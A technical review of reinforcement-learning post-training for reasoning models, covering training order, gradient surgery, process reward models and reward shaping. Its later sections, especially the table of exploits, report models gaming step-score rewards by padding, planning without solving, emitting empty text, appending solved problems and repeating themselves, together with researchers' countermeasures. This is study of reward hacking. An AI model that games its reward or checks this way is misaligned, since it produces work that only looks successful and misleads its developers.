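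The mixture's lead over the best order is small, and in the first set it comes entirely from logic, since the gain in science and the loss in mathematics nearly cancel. The logic scores depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. The model trained only on logic scored 97.7% at the end of its training curve but 88.1% in the later comparison. A stronger reason to prefer the mixture is that developers don't have to choose an order. A developer who picks one without testing all six is more likely to get an average result than the best one.

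### When the better order depends on the model

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of sequential and mixed training, on mathematics and general conversation. Both methods used the same number of training steps. The table shows the average for each method over all tests, including some outside both domains.

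| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then conversation | 39.7 | 27.9 |
| Conversation, then mathematics | 42.0 | 21.5 |
| Mixture | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixture with modular gradient surgery | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Training on conversation before mathematics worked better than the reverse order for Qwen but worse for Llama. For both models, plain mixing scored between the two orders. Llama's loss came mostly from forgetting its conversation training. Its average conversation score was 31.0 when conversation came last and −0.1 when mathematics followed it (one of the tests allows negative scores).

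An early stage can also make later learning harder. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training lowers entropy, while conversation training raises it. When Qwen learned mathematics first, it started the conversation stage with less varied responses and ended 9.6 points below a model trained only on conversation. When it learned conversation first, it ended 1.3 points below a model trained only on mathematics.

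Mixing has a different problem. Each domain contributes a gradient, the direction in which the parameters should change to raise that domain's reward, and two domains can pull in partly opposite directions. Gradient surgery detects a conflict when the dot product of the two gradients is negative, and then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

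Suppose a model has two parameters, with a mathematics gradient of (1, 0) and a conversation gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which to a first approximation leaves mathematics unchanged. Gradient surgery turns the gradients into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5). This update improves mathematics and makes as much progress on conversation as the plain sum.

The modular version does this separately for each component of the network, so a conflict in one component doesn't alter the updates to the rest. It beat plain mixing by 4.5 points with Qwen and 4.3 with Llama. Applying gradient surgery, an older idea, to the whole network at once already gave 44.2 with Qwen and 30.1 with Llama, so most of the gain came from the surgery itself. With instruction-following as a third domain, the modular version had a clearer lead on Llama, at 32.6 compared with 30.3. These results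 suggest that conflicting skills don't necessarily need separate stages, since a single mixed stage with a better way of combining gradients beat staged training in either order.

### Does reinforcement learning resist forgetting?

*Nemotron-Cascade* argues that training with reinforcement learning in successive stages causes little forgetting. The model generates its own training data, so an old behaviour keeps appearing as long as it earns reward. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, examples from an earlier domain disappear from the data, and updates push the model towards the new text. The rewards for different domains also overlap, because less rambling and fewer invented facts help in almost every domain.

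The researchers do expect forgetting when rewards conflict on similar prompts, for example if one favours short answers and another detailed steps. They therefore removed mathematics and programming problems from the preference stage. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics problems in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

The argument covers only behaviours that the new stage's prompts call for. In a mathematics-only stage, the model never answers a science question, so the reward can't reflect a loss in science. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model's science score fell from 38.3% after training on science to 25.4% after further training on mathematics. When they trained on mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8% on science.

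Some of what the model learned from science training and later lost may have been how to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than science. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The untrained model scored only about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable answer. Nvidia's models had already learned answer formats and most of their skills from extensive fine-tuning, so they had less to lose.

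This difference in starting models could explain why the cascade held up better than the sequences in the controlled experiments. But later work at Nvidia by Yang, Liu and colleagues weakens the stronger form of the claim. They report that a well-chosen order greatly reduces forgetting without eliminating it, and that scores drift more as the number of tasks grows. They added the distillation stage to correct this. The remaining case for a cascade is largely practical. Training on one domain at a time saves compute because the responses have similar lengths and scoring times, and it lets developers adjust the settings for each domain separately.

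### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Some stages prepare the model for reinforcement learning on a single skill. Mid-training, for example, continues pretraining on narrower data that is closer to the problems the model will be given later. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested mid-training under a fixed compute budget in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*.

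They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic stories that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then divided a budget between mid-training and GRPO, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare the costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

Here N is the number of problems, r is the number of responses to each problem (6), and L is the length in tokens (2,048). One problem in reinforcement learning therefore counts as about 20,500 tokens, the same as mid-training on ten worked solutions of that length.

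Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which no stage had included. Using 80% of the budget for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training worked best on these hardest problems, while using 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

The two kinds of training used equal compute but gave the model different amounts of information. During mid-training, the model trained on correct solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, whereas reinforcement learning only scored its attempts. The study also used very small models and one family of artificial problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large models. But the direction of the effect agrees with the earlier finding that Llama-3.2-3B improved much more from reinforcement learning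 after additional pretraining on mathematical text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a small amount of pretraining data can be enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They presented the same kinds of calculation in a new type of story. When stories of this type made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to them. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems in the new setting, although pretraining had included only the simplest ones.

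## How process reward models score steps and enter training

A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution, so training can reward good steps and penalize bad ones whether or not the response succeeds. Outcome rewards don't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. On-policy distillation does, but it needs a teacher that already has the skill.

### What a PRM takes in and gives out

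The usual PRM is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The input is the problem and the solution, with a blank line after each step. The model reads the whole text in one pass, and the new layer produces a score between 0 and 1 at each blank line. Each score depends only on the problem and the steps up to that point.

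*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions three ways researchers define a step's score: whether the step is correct, the chance of reaching the right answer from there, and how much the step changed that chance. These definitions can give the same step different scores. Restating the problem is correct but doesn't change the chance of success, while an arithmetic slip is incorrect but barely lowers that chance if the model usually notices and fixes it. A wrong attempt can even help by ruling out an approach, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They add that reasoning doesn't come divided into steps, so developers have to choose a rule for dividing it, such as starting a new step at each blank line.

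### Where step labels come from

PRM800K, a 2023 mathematics dataset, contains steps that people marked as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, note that its annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. Marking steps by hand is also slow and expensive.

Math-Shepherd, a later dataset, replaced the annotators with repeated sampling. A language model completes a solution several times from the end of a given step. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. A step with 1 success in 8 therefore has a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1.

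Yuan and colleagues argue that hard labels overestimate a step's value, while soft labels underestimate it on difficult problems, where the completing model often fails even after a good step. Soft labels are also noisy, with a standard error of 0.15 for 8 completions per step and a true success rate of 0.75. At 8 completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting such labels takes 38.8 times as much compute as training a model on final answers.

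A program can label steps exactly in domains where it can evaluate every step. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles, in which software can find the best move from any position. An optimal move scores 1, a valid but slower one 0.75, one that requires backtracking 0.5, one that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, and an impossible one 0. They obtained about a million labelled steps without sampling from a language model. Adding these steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd produced better PRMs, even for mathematics.

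A PRM can also learn from final answers alone, if training combines its step scores into one prediction for the whole solution. Jia and colleagues have their PRM estimate, at each step, the probability that the solution already contains an error. Averaging these probabilities treats all steps as equally responsible for a wrong answer. Using only the highest probability fits the idea that a single error spoils a solution, but in their test the PRM then learned to judge only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to earlier steps. They use a weighted average instead, which gives steps with higher error probabilities more influence but still counts the others. The weights are proportional to exp(p/α), where p is the error probability. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and an α of 0.5, the weights are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69, and the combined prediction is 0.67.

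### Scorers that write a critique first

Some PRMs write out their reasoning before scoring. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026) trains such a model with a method called TIPS. The model checks the solution in writing, labels each step 1 or 0, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards the model only for getting that prediction right. Critiques that find the real error are more likely to lead to a correct prediction, so training reinforces careful checking without step labels in the training data.

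In one example, the problem is to compute 0 raised to an enormous power. The solution correctly identifies the exponent as a large positive number, but then applies the rule that a positive number to the power 0 equals 1. The critique explains that this swaps the base and the exponent, and it marks the first paragraph as correct and the other two as incorrect.

The table shows scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. All the models are versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct except the one trained on human labels, which has 7 billion parameters.

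| Type of scorer | Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Scores only | Repeated completions | 61.7 |
| Scores only (implicit PRM, explained below) | 197,000 final answers | 41.5 |
| Critique first | None | 63.8 |
| Critique first (TIPS) | 3,200 final answers | 77.7 |

Even without training, the model that writes a critique beats the three that only output scores. TIPS training raised its score by 13.9 points with the critique, but by only 0.7 when Fan and colleagues had it output labels alone. Writing a critique therefore seems to matter at least as much as the source of the labels. It is also much slower, since the output averages about 1,800 tokens with a critique and 48 without.

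Training on the final prediction doesn't always improve the step labels. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictions kept improving while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, which suggests that the model learned a shortcut. The gains were also smaller on tasks for tool-using agents, where a failure may come from a missing action rather than a visibly wrong step.

### Filtering data and choosing answers

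Developers can use a PRM to select training data without training the model to maximize the PRM's scores directly. For example, they could discard every solution with a step score below 0.5, even if its final answer is right, and fine-tune the model on the rest. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between these two uses for rewards in general.

At test time, a PRM can choose among several answers to the same problem. A common method rates each answer by its lowest step score. An answer with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on every step, but it loses because its rating is 0.2. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used a close approximation of this method to choose among 1,024 answers to each competition problem. The chosen answers were right 62.6% of the time, compared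 with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

Unlike both of these uses, reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model to raise its PRM scores, so the model can learn to write steps that score well without being useful. How easily this happens depends partly on how the software turns scores into rewards.

### Adding scores or taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues assign each step's reward to its last token. The return at any point in a response is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end. The advantage is the return minus a baseline computed from other responses to the same problem. The table shows three ways of using the same four scores. The last column uses an assumed PRM score of 0.5 for the problem before the first step.

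| Step | Score | Return when scores are added | Return when the minimum counts | Reward as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.5 |

Adding the scores gives the response 2.6. A filler step that restates the problem and scores 0.9 would raise the total to 3.5. Any step with a positive score increases the sum, so adding rewards padding even when the filler scores low. Adding also accumulates the PRM's errors, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes.

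PURE, a method by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, values a response by its lowest score, which here is 0.2 with or without the filler. Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). With T at 0.1, as in their experiments, the weighted scores in the example are 0.001, 0.002, 0.198 and 0.005, which add up to 0.205. Adding the filler step raises the total only to 0.206. A drawback is that one mistaken low score can determine the value of a whole response, while improving any other step hardly changes it.

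Subtracting a baseline at every step can make training favour responses with fewer steps. Suppose the baseline is the other responses' average of 0.05 per step. A response with four steps then loses 0.2 and one with eight loses 0.4, even if their minimum scores are equal. PURE avoids this by averaging over the maximum number of tokens instead of the number of steps.

### Potential-based shaping

Another way to stop padding from paying is to reward the change in score from one step to the next:

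reward for step t = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

Here Φ, the potential, measures how promising the solution is so far. In the table, the differences are +0.4, −0.1, −0.6 and +0.5. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A filler step with a score of 0.9 earns nothing if it is inserted after step 1. If it is inserted after step 3, it earns +0.7, but step 4 then earns −0.2 instead of +0.5, so the total is still 0.2.

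Filler at the end would still be rewarded, because it would raise the last score from 0.7 to 0.9. Potential-based shaping therefore sets the potential after the final step to the same value for every response, usually zero. The differences then add up to −0.5 for every response to this problem, and only the outcome reward determines which response has the highest total. This is why shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, a result that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces to work from 1999. Shaping can still speed up training in theory, and a real run may level off at a different score because it tries only a small share of the possible responses.

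*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites this guarantee as a reason to use PRMs for reasoning. But the guarantee covers rewards defined as differences in potential, so recipes that add up raw step scores don't have it. *SHAPE* (2026) modifies the formula with a discount factor γ that depends on length. If the reward is γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁ and γ is 0.95, a filler step that leaves the potential at 0.9 earns 0.855 − 0.9 = −0.045, which penalizes padding.

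### Combining step rewards with the final answer

Most recipes combine process rewards with an outcome reward. PURE computes an advantage for each and adds the two. For the outcome part, it subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. If 2 of 8 responses are correct, a correct one gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If all 8 are wrong, this part is zero, but the process part can still be higher for some responses than for others. A PRM can therefore provide a learning signal where GRPO has none, though in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, described earlier, such a signal didn't lead to any successes.

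PRMs sometimes give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. To correct for this, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average process score of the wrong responses from each wrong response's score. Three wrong responses with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 then get +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so wrong answers gain nothing on average. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PAPO, which uses process scores only to compare correct responses with each other. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) makes the process reward temporary, reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30.

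### VinePPO

VinePPO needs no PRM because it scores each step by the change in the model's own success rate. It measures that rate the same way Math-Shepherd does, but its estimates always reflect the model's current ability, and there is no learned scorer to exploit.

*VinePPO* (2025), by Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, samples 9 completions from the start of each step to estimate success rates. The model doesn't train on these completions. Every token in a step gets the same advantage. The estimates replace PPO's value model, which for most of training identified the best of five sampled next steps barely more often than chance.

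This method requires generating extra text. A ten-step response needs 9 completions from each of 10 starting points, or 90 in total. If the steps are equally long, that is about as much text as 50 full responses. In practice, each iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Doubling the length of a response doubles both the number of starting points and the average length of a completion, so the amount of generated text quadruples.

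### Implicit process rewards

Implicit PRMs learn from final answers but produce a reward for every token. They compare two language models, a trainable scorer and a reference copy:

reward for a token = β log(scorer's probability / reference's probability)

If β is 0.05 and the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference gives 0.3, the reward is +0.035. If the scorer instead gives it 0.1, the reward is −0.055. On-policy distillation uses a similar ratio, but here the scorer must still be trained. Training adjusts its probabilities so that the sum of the rewards is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones.

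Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum up to any point equals a kind of average of the total rewards r of all possible completions:

β log E[exp(r/β)]

The average is over completions by the reference model. The result approaches the ordinary average, as in a soft label, when β is very large, and the maximum, as in a hard label, when β is very small. Suppose 1 in 8 completions has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At a β of 0.05, the result is 0.90, much closer to the hard label of 1 than to the soft label of 0.125.

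The proof shows that the token rewards are consistent with the scorer's ratings of complete responses, but not that those ratings are correct. The implicit PRM's low ProcessBench score suggests that it often fails to locate errors. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that implicit rewards can depend on superficial features of the wording and transfer less well to new kinds of data.

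PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, trains the scorer during reinforcement learning:

1. The policy (the model being trained to reason), the scorer and the reference all start as copies of the same model.
2. The policy writes 4 responses to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
3. The software drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
4. The scorer and the reference compute a reward for every token.
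5. The scorer trains on the checked answers.
6. The policy trains on the sum of the process and outcome advantages.

At first the scorer and the reference agree on every token, so all process rewards are zero and become informative only as the scorer learns. Each reward is the difference between two successive values, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed, as in potential-based shaping. But PRIME doesn't hold the final value constant, so a response can still get a higher reward if the scorer overrates it. The outcome reward and the scorer's continued training both counteract this.

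### What each method costs

The table compares what each method adds to outcome-only GRPO, which already needs a known final answer for every problem.

| Method | Extra labels | Extra models in memory | Retraining during the run | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with human labels | Every step, by hand | Scorer | Needs new hand labels | None |
| PRM with labels from completions | About 8 completions per step | Scorer | Needs new completions | None |
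| PRM that writes critiques (TIPS) | None | Scorer | Can use final answers | One critique per response |
| PRIME | None | Scorer and reference | At every training step | None |
| VinePPO | None | None | None | 9 completions per step |

Retraining matters because a PRM learns from one set of responses, and the policy's responses change during training. Cui and colleagues found that a fixed PRM became less accurate during a run, while one they kept updating became more accurate. Updating takes little extra work when the PRM learns from final answers, because the run already checks those. Labels from repeated completions would have to be generated again for each new set of responses, which Cui and colleagues estimate would take about ten times the usual amount of sampling.

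Training a scorer also takes much more memory than running a fixed one. At two bytes per parameter, a fixed PRM with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that training a value model of that size takes 112 gigabytes, including the optimizer, and a trainable scorer should need about the same. PRIME can save some memory by using the policy's own probabilities as the reference, and doing so gave similar training rewards in Cui and colleagues' test.

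## What process rewards add to outcome rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the development of R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. General reasoning has no obvious division into steps. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labelling doesn't scale. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek concluded that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small relative to the extra computation.

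DeepSeek gives no scores in its account and says its failures don't prove the approach unworkable. Its example of reward hacking involves a different kind of scorer, a reward model for helpfulness. During that run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

Judging steps has since become easier. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. But at that accuracy, if errors were independent, every step of a ten-step solution would be labelled correctly only 31% of the time. Defining a step is still awkward. Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues had to fine-tune their model on 113,000 problems whose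 solutions had marked steps, so that the PRM could read its responses. Reward hacking also persists, although checking some final answers reduces it.

### Final accuracy

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues tested PURE, which values a response by its lowest step score, on three models and about 8,000 competition problems. They trained each model with checked final answers, with a PRM's step scores, or with both. In the combined runs, a program checked final answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

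| Model | Before training | Outcome only | PRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM alone did about as well as training with checked answers, and training with both beat checked answers alone by 2.7 to 5.0 points. The largest lead, 5.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the least reliable because 4.5 of those points come from a single test of 40 problems, on which the combined model solved 33 and the outcome-only model 24. The other two leads are spread over more tests. All the scores are noisy because each model attempted each problem only once, and they are probably a little high because they come from the best model saved during each run.

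*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes PROGRS, a method that subtracts the average process score of the wrong responses from each wrong response's score. In one example, the model had to maximize a fraction with four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the correct maximum is about 0.81. The argument was fluent and scored 0.736. Subtracting the 0.643 average for the group's wrong responses left a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

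The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on hard competition problems and compared PROGRS with outcome-only DAPO.

| Training | Responses per problem | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% | 31.5% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1% | 34.4% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 35.6% |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 8 | 67.8% | 32.2% |

With 8 responses per problem, PROGRS led by 4.9 points on average. Without the subtraction, more than two thirds of that lead disappeared, and the MATH-500 score fell below that of outcome-only training. Four other ways of using step scores, including rewarding each step directly, reached only 61% to 66% on MATH-500 with 4 responses per problem. Careless use of a PRM's scores can therefore make results worse.

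The advantage did not fully carry over to a larger model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS averaged 42.1%, while the better of two outcome-only runs averaged 42.6%. PROGRS scored higher on three tests, including MATH-500, and lower on the other three.

The size of the scorer may explain this. The PRM had 7 billion parameters in both experiments, so it was nearly five times as large as the small model but no larger than the big one. A strong scorer adds information that an outcome-only run doesn't get. PURE's scorer did too, because it had learned from the 800,000 human step labels in PRM800K. These comparisons hold the model and the problems fixed, but not the information available in training. A fairer baseline would give the outcome-only model some of that information, for example by fine-tuning it on solutions that the scorer rates highly.

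Rahman and colleagues found that a better judge can matter more than a denser reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems, starting every run from the same fine-tuned model. The average score on six tests was 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers, 44.1% when it came from a PRM that only labelled steps, and 47.4% when it came from a PRM that explained each label in writing. The last run used no known answers in training. In these runs, the model received only the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict, so its reward was no denser than an outcome reward. Written checks may have helped because they can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

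They then used the step labels directly, cancelling the update for any step whose label disagreed with the verdict. For example, a correct step in a failed solution no longer lost probability. This raised average accuracy on three tests from 41.1% to 44.0%. Two of those tests have only 30 problems each, so three more correct answers on them would produce a gain that large.

The evidence for PRIME, Cui and colleagues' implicit method, is less direct. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues measured an average of 48.9% for the released PRIME model, up from 39.5% for its base model. Their own outcome-only run from that base model reached 48.3%. Rahman and colleagues list PRIME at 43.6% on their six tests, slightly below their outcome-only run. PRIME's final accuracy therefore looks similar to that of good outcome-only recipes. But the groups used different problems and fine-tuning data, and neither retrained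 PRIME, so these figures are not a replication.

### Faster learning

PURE's clearest benefit is faster training. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. A higher learning rate doesn't explain this, because the combined run used the same rate as the outcome-only run and the PRM-only run used half that rate.

Comparing step counts leaves out the compute needed for scoring. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token and six to train on it. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 56 billion operations to write and train on each token, and a PRM of the same size adds 14 billion, or 25%, to read it. Taking 30% as many steps, with each using 25% more compute, would still reduce the total to about 38% of what it would be without the PRM. That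 figure excludes training the PRM and collecting its labels.

With the small model, PROGRS uses more operations per token for scoring (about 14 billion) than for training (about 12 billion). PROGRS with 8 responses per problem therefore needs roughly as much arithmetic as outcome-only training with 16, if the responses are equally long. In that comparison, PROGRS still led by 4.1 points on average. The difference in running time could be smaller or larger than the difference in arithmetic, because processors read a finished response more efficiently than they write one.

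Some of the gains in final accuracy may come from faster learning, in which case a longer outcome-only run might have caught up. PURE's runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps of 512 responses each, or at most about half a million responses, while the simple recipe of He, Qu and colleagues used about 9 million. None of the comparisons above includes a fitted curve to estimate where accuracy would level off.

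### Whether the reasoning becomes more valid

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and an outcome reward does nothing to discourage this. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of checking steps in their synthetic arithmetic stories. Each story has a known graph of which quantity depends on which, so a program can check every step exactly. They combined the two rewards as

R = α × outcome + (1 − α) × share of correct steps

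The best mixture had an α of 0.2, so a response with the right answer and 9 of 10 correct steps gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A strict version, also tested, gives the same response no reward because one step is wrong.

Including the step check raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems longer than any in training, and the models made fewer structural errors. The strict version also helped. But the evaluation counted a response as correct only if its answer and all its steps were right, so the result is good evidence that step rewards make reasoning more valid, but it doesn't show that more final answers were correct. The check also made no mistakes, while every learned PRM makes some.

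Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems with five different rewards. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses much longer than the reference.

| Weight of process reward | Accuracy on 1,319 problems | Responses with valid reasoning, of 45 |
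|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% |

Process-only training gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning, with long responses that often contradicted themselves. Palandye and colleagues conclude that it improved the reasoning, but their own measurements show the opposite. Adding a little outcome reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and was associated with much more valid reasoning, though 45 problems are too few to be sure of the size of the difference.

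The 10-point gain in accuracy should also be interpreted cautiously, because the "process only" reward still included some outcome information. It drew on the intermediate results in the reference solutions, and the last of these is usually the final answer. When the process reward had a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with outcome-only training. The researchers suggest that conflicting signals may have caused the drop, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

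### How models exploit step scores

In PURE's experiments, adding up the scores of the reasoning steps made training collapse at training step 25. By training step 80, accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The PRM gave higher scores to reasoning steps that planned a solution than to those that attempted one, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead delayed the failure to about training step 270, when the process reward climbed while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Every PRM-only run eventually failed in this way.

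*PRPO* (2026) attributes the collapse of process-only training to fluctuating step scores, which send conflicting signals within a response. It says that PURE's use of the minimum can prevent this but discards most of the information in the higher scores. *PRPO* instead aligns the distribution of process rewards with the outcome reward.

The table lists ways in which models exploited step scores or a PRM's verdict, and what the researchers did about them.

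| Behaviour | Why it earned reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without solving | Planning steps scored higher, and the scores were added | Use the lowest score |
| One enormous step | The baseline penalized responses with more steps | Compute the baseline per token |
| "Thank you." or an empty response | The PRM scored the text before knowing that nothing would follow | Check answers for 10% of problems |
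| Appending another problem, already solved | The PRM judged the appended problem instead | Allow one answer and no text after it |
| Splitting simple operations into many steps | Easy steps raised the share of correct ones | Penalize extra steps, or use only the verdict |
| Putting the whole solution in one step | The reward was divided by the number of steps | Add a penalty for using too few steps |

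The first three rows come from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues and the rest from Rahman and colleagues. Splitting correct work into more steps raises the step score because a mistake then makes up a smaller share of the steps. A solution with 3 correct steps out of 4 has a step score of 0.75, but if the model divides the correct work into 11 steps, the score rises to 11/12, or 0.92, even though the mistake remains.

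In the most extreme case, appending a solved problem, the PRM gave perfect scores while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Judged by training reward alone, the run would have looked very successful, so developers need to track accuracy on problems with known answers even when the reward doesn't use those answers.

Checking answers doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some responses with correct final answers had begun to repeat themselves at great length. These responses passed the answer check, and the PRM's training data had contained no such repetition. Giving them no reward barely helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

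The same behaviour occurs outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques raised its process reward by repeating the same criticism, while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repeated arguments first. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), models earned a length reward by adding blank lines or identical steps, and some runs never recovered. The remedies were to reward length in gradual stages and to give no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

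Replacing the PRM with a simple vote was no safer. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each answer that matched the most common of 16 answers. Performance was level with outcome-only training at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Where step rewards should help most

An outcome reward should be least informative in long tasks, where a single late error can spoil many good steps. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, studied this with questions that require combining facts from many documents. Their method, LongPAS, leaves correct responses alone and reduces the penalty on good steps in wrong ones:

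step's advantage = response's advantage × (1 − validity × similarity)

A large language model judges each step's validity as 1 or 0. Similarity measures how closely the step resembles a reference solution, which the model being trained writes with the help of a known chain of facts. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, a valid step with a similarity of 0.8 gets −0.12, and an invalid step keeps −0.58. No step in a wrong response gets a positive advantage, so adding plausible steps to a failed answer is not rewarded.

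On FRAMES, a test that requires reading up to 15 articles, LongPAS beat GRPO by 2.0 to 4.8 points with six models. The known chains of facts give LongPAS extra information, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on responses that a stronger model wrote using the same chains reached 55.1%, compared with 60.9% for GRPO and 64.9% for LongPAS.

The results don't clearly show that the benefit grows with the length of the task. On questions with at least seven links between facts, LongPAS led GRPO by 4.1 points, almost the same as its 4.0-point lead on the whole test. On LongBench v2, another long-document test, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 9.7 points higher with LongPAS than with GRPO. But GRPO lowered that model's score from 48.3% to 44.5%, which accounts for 3.8 points of the gap.

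Stability may also explain some of the gains in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data over many steps. With outcome rewards alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The agent trained with process rewards scored 78.7% on the DABench test, higher than with outcome rewards alone. But clip-higher and fewer updates per batch can also prevent entropy collapse, and neither needs a PRM. A comparison with an outcome-only run stabilized in these ways would show how much the process rewards add.

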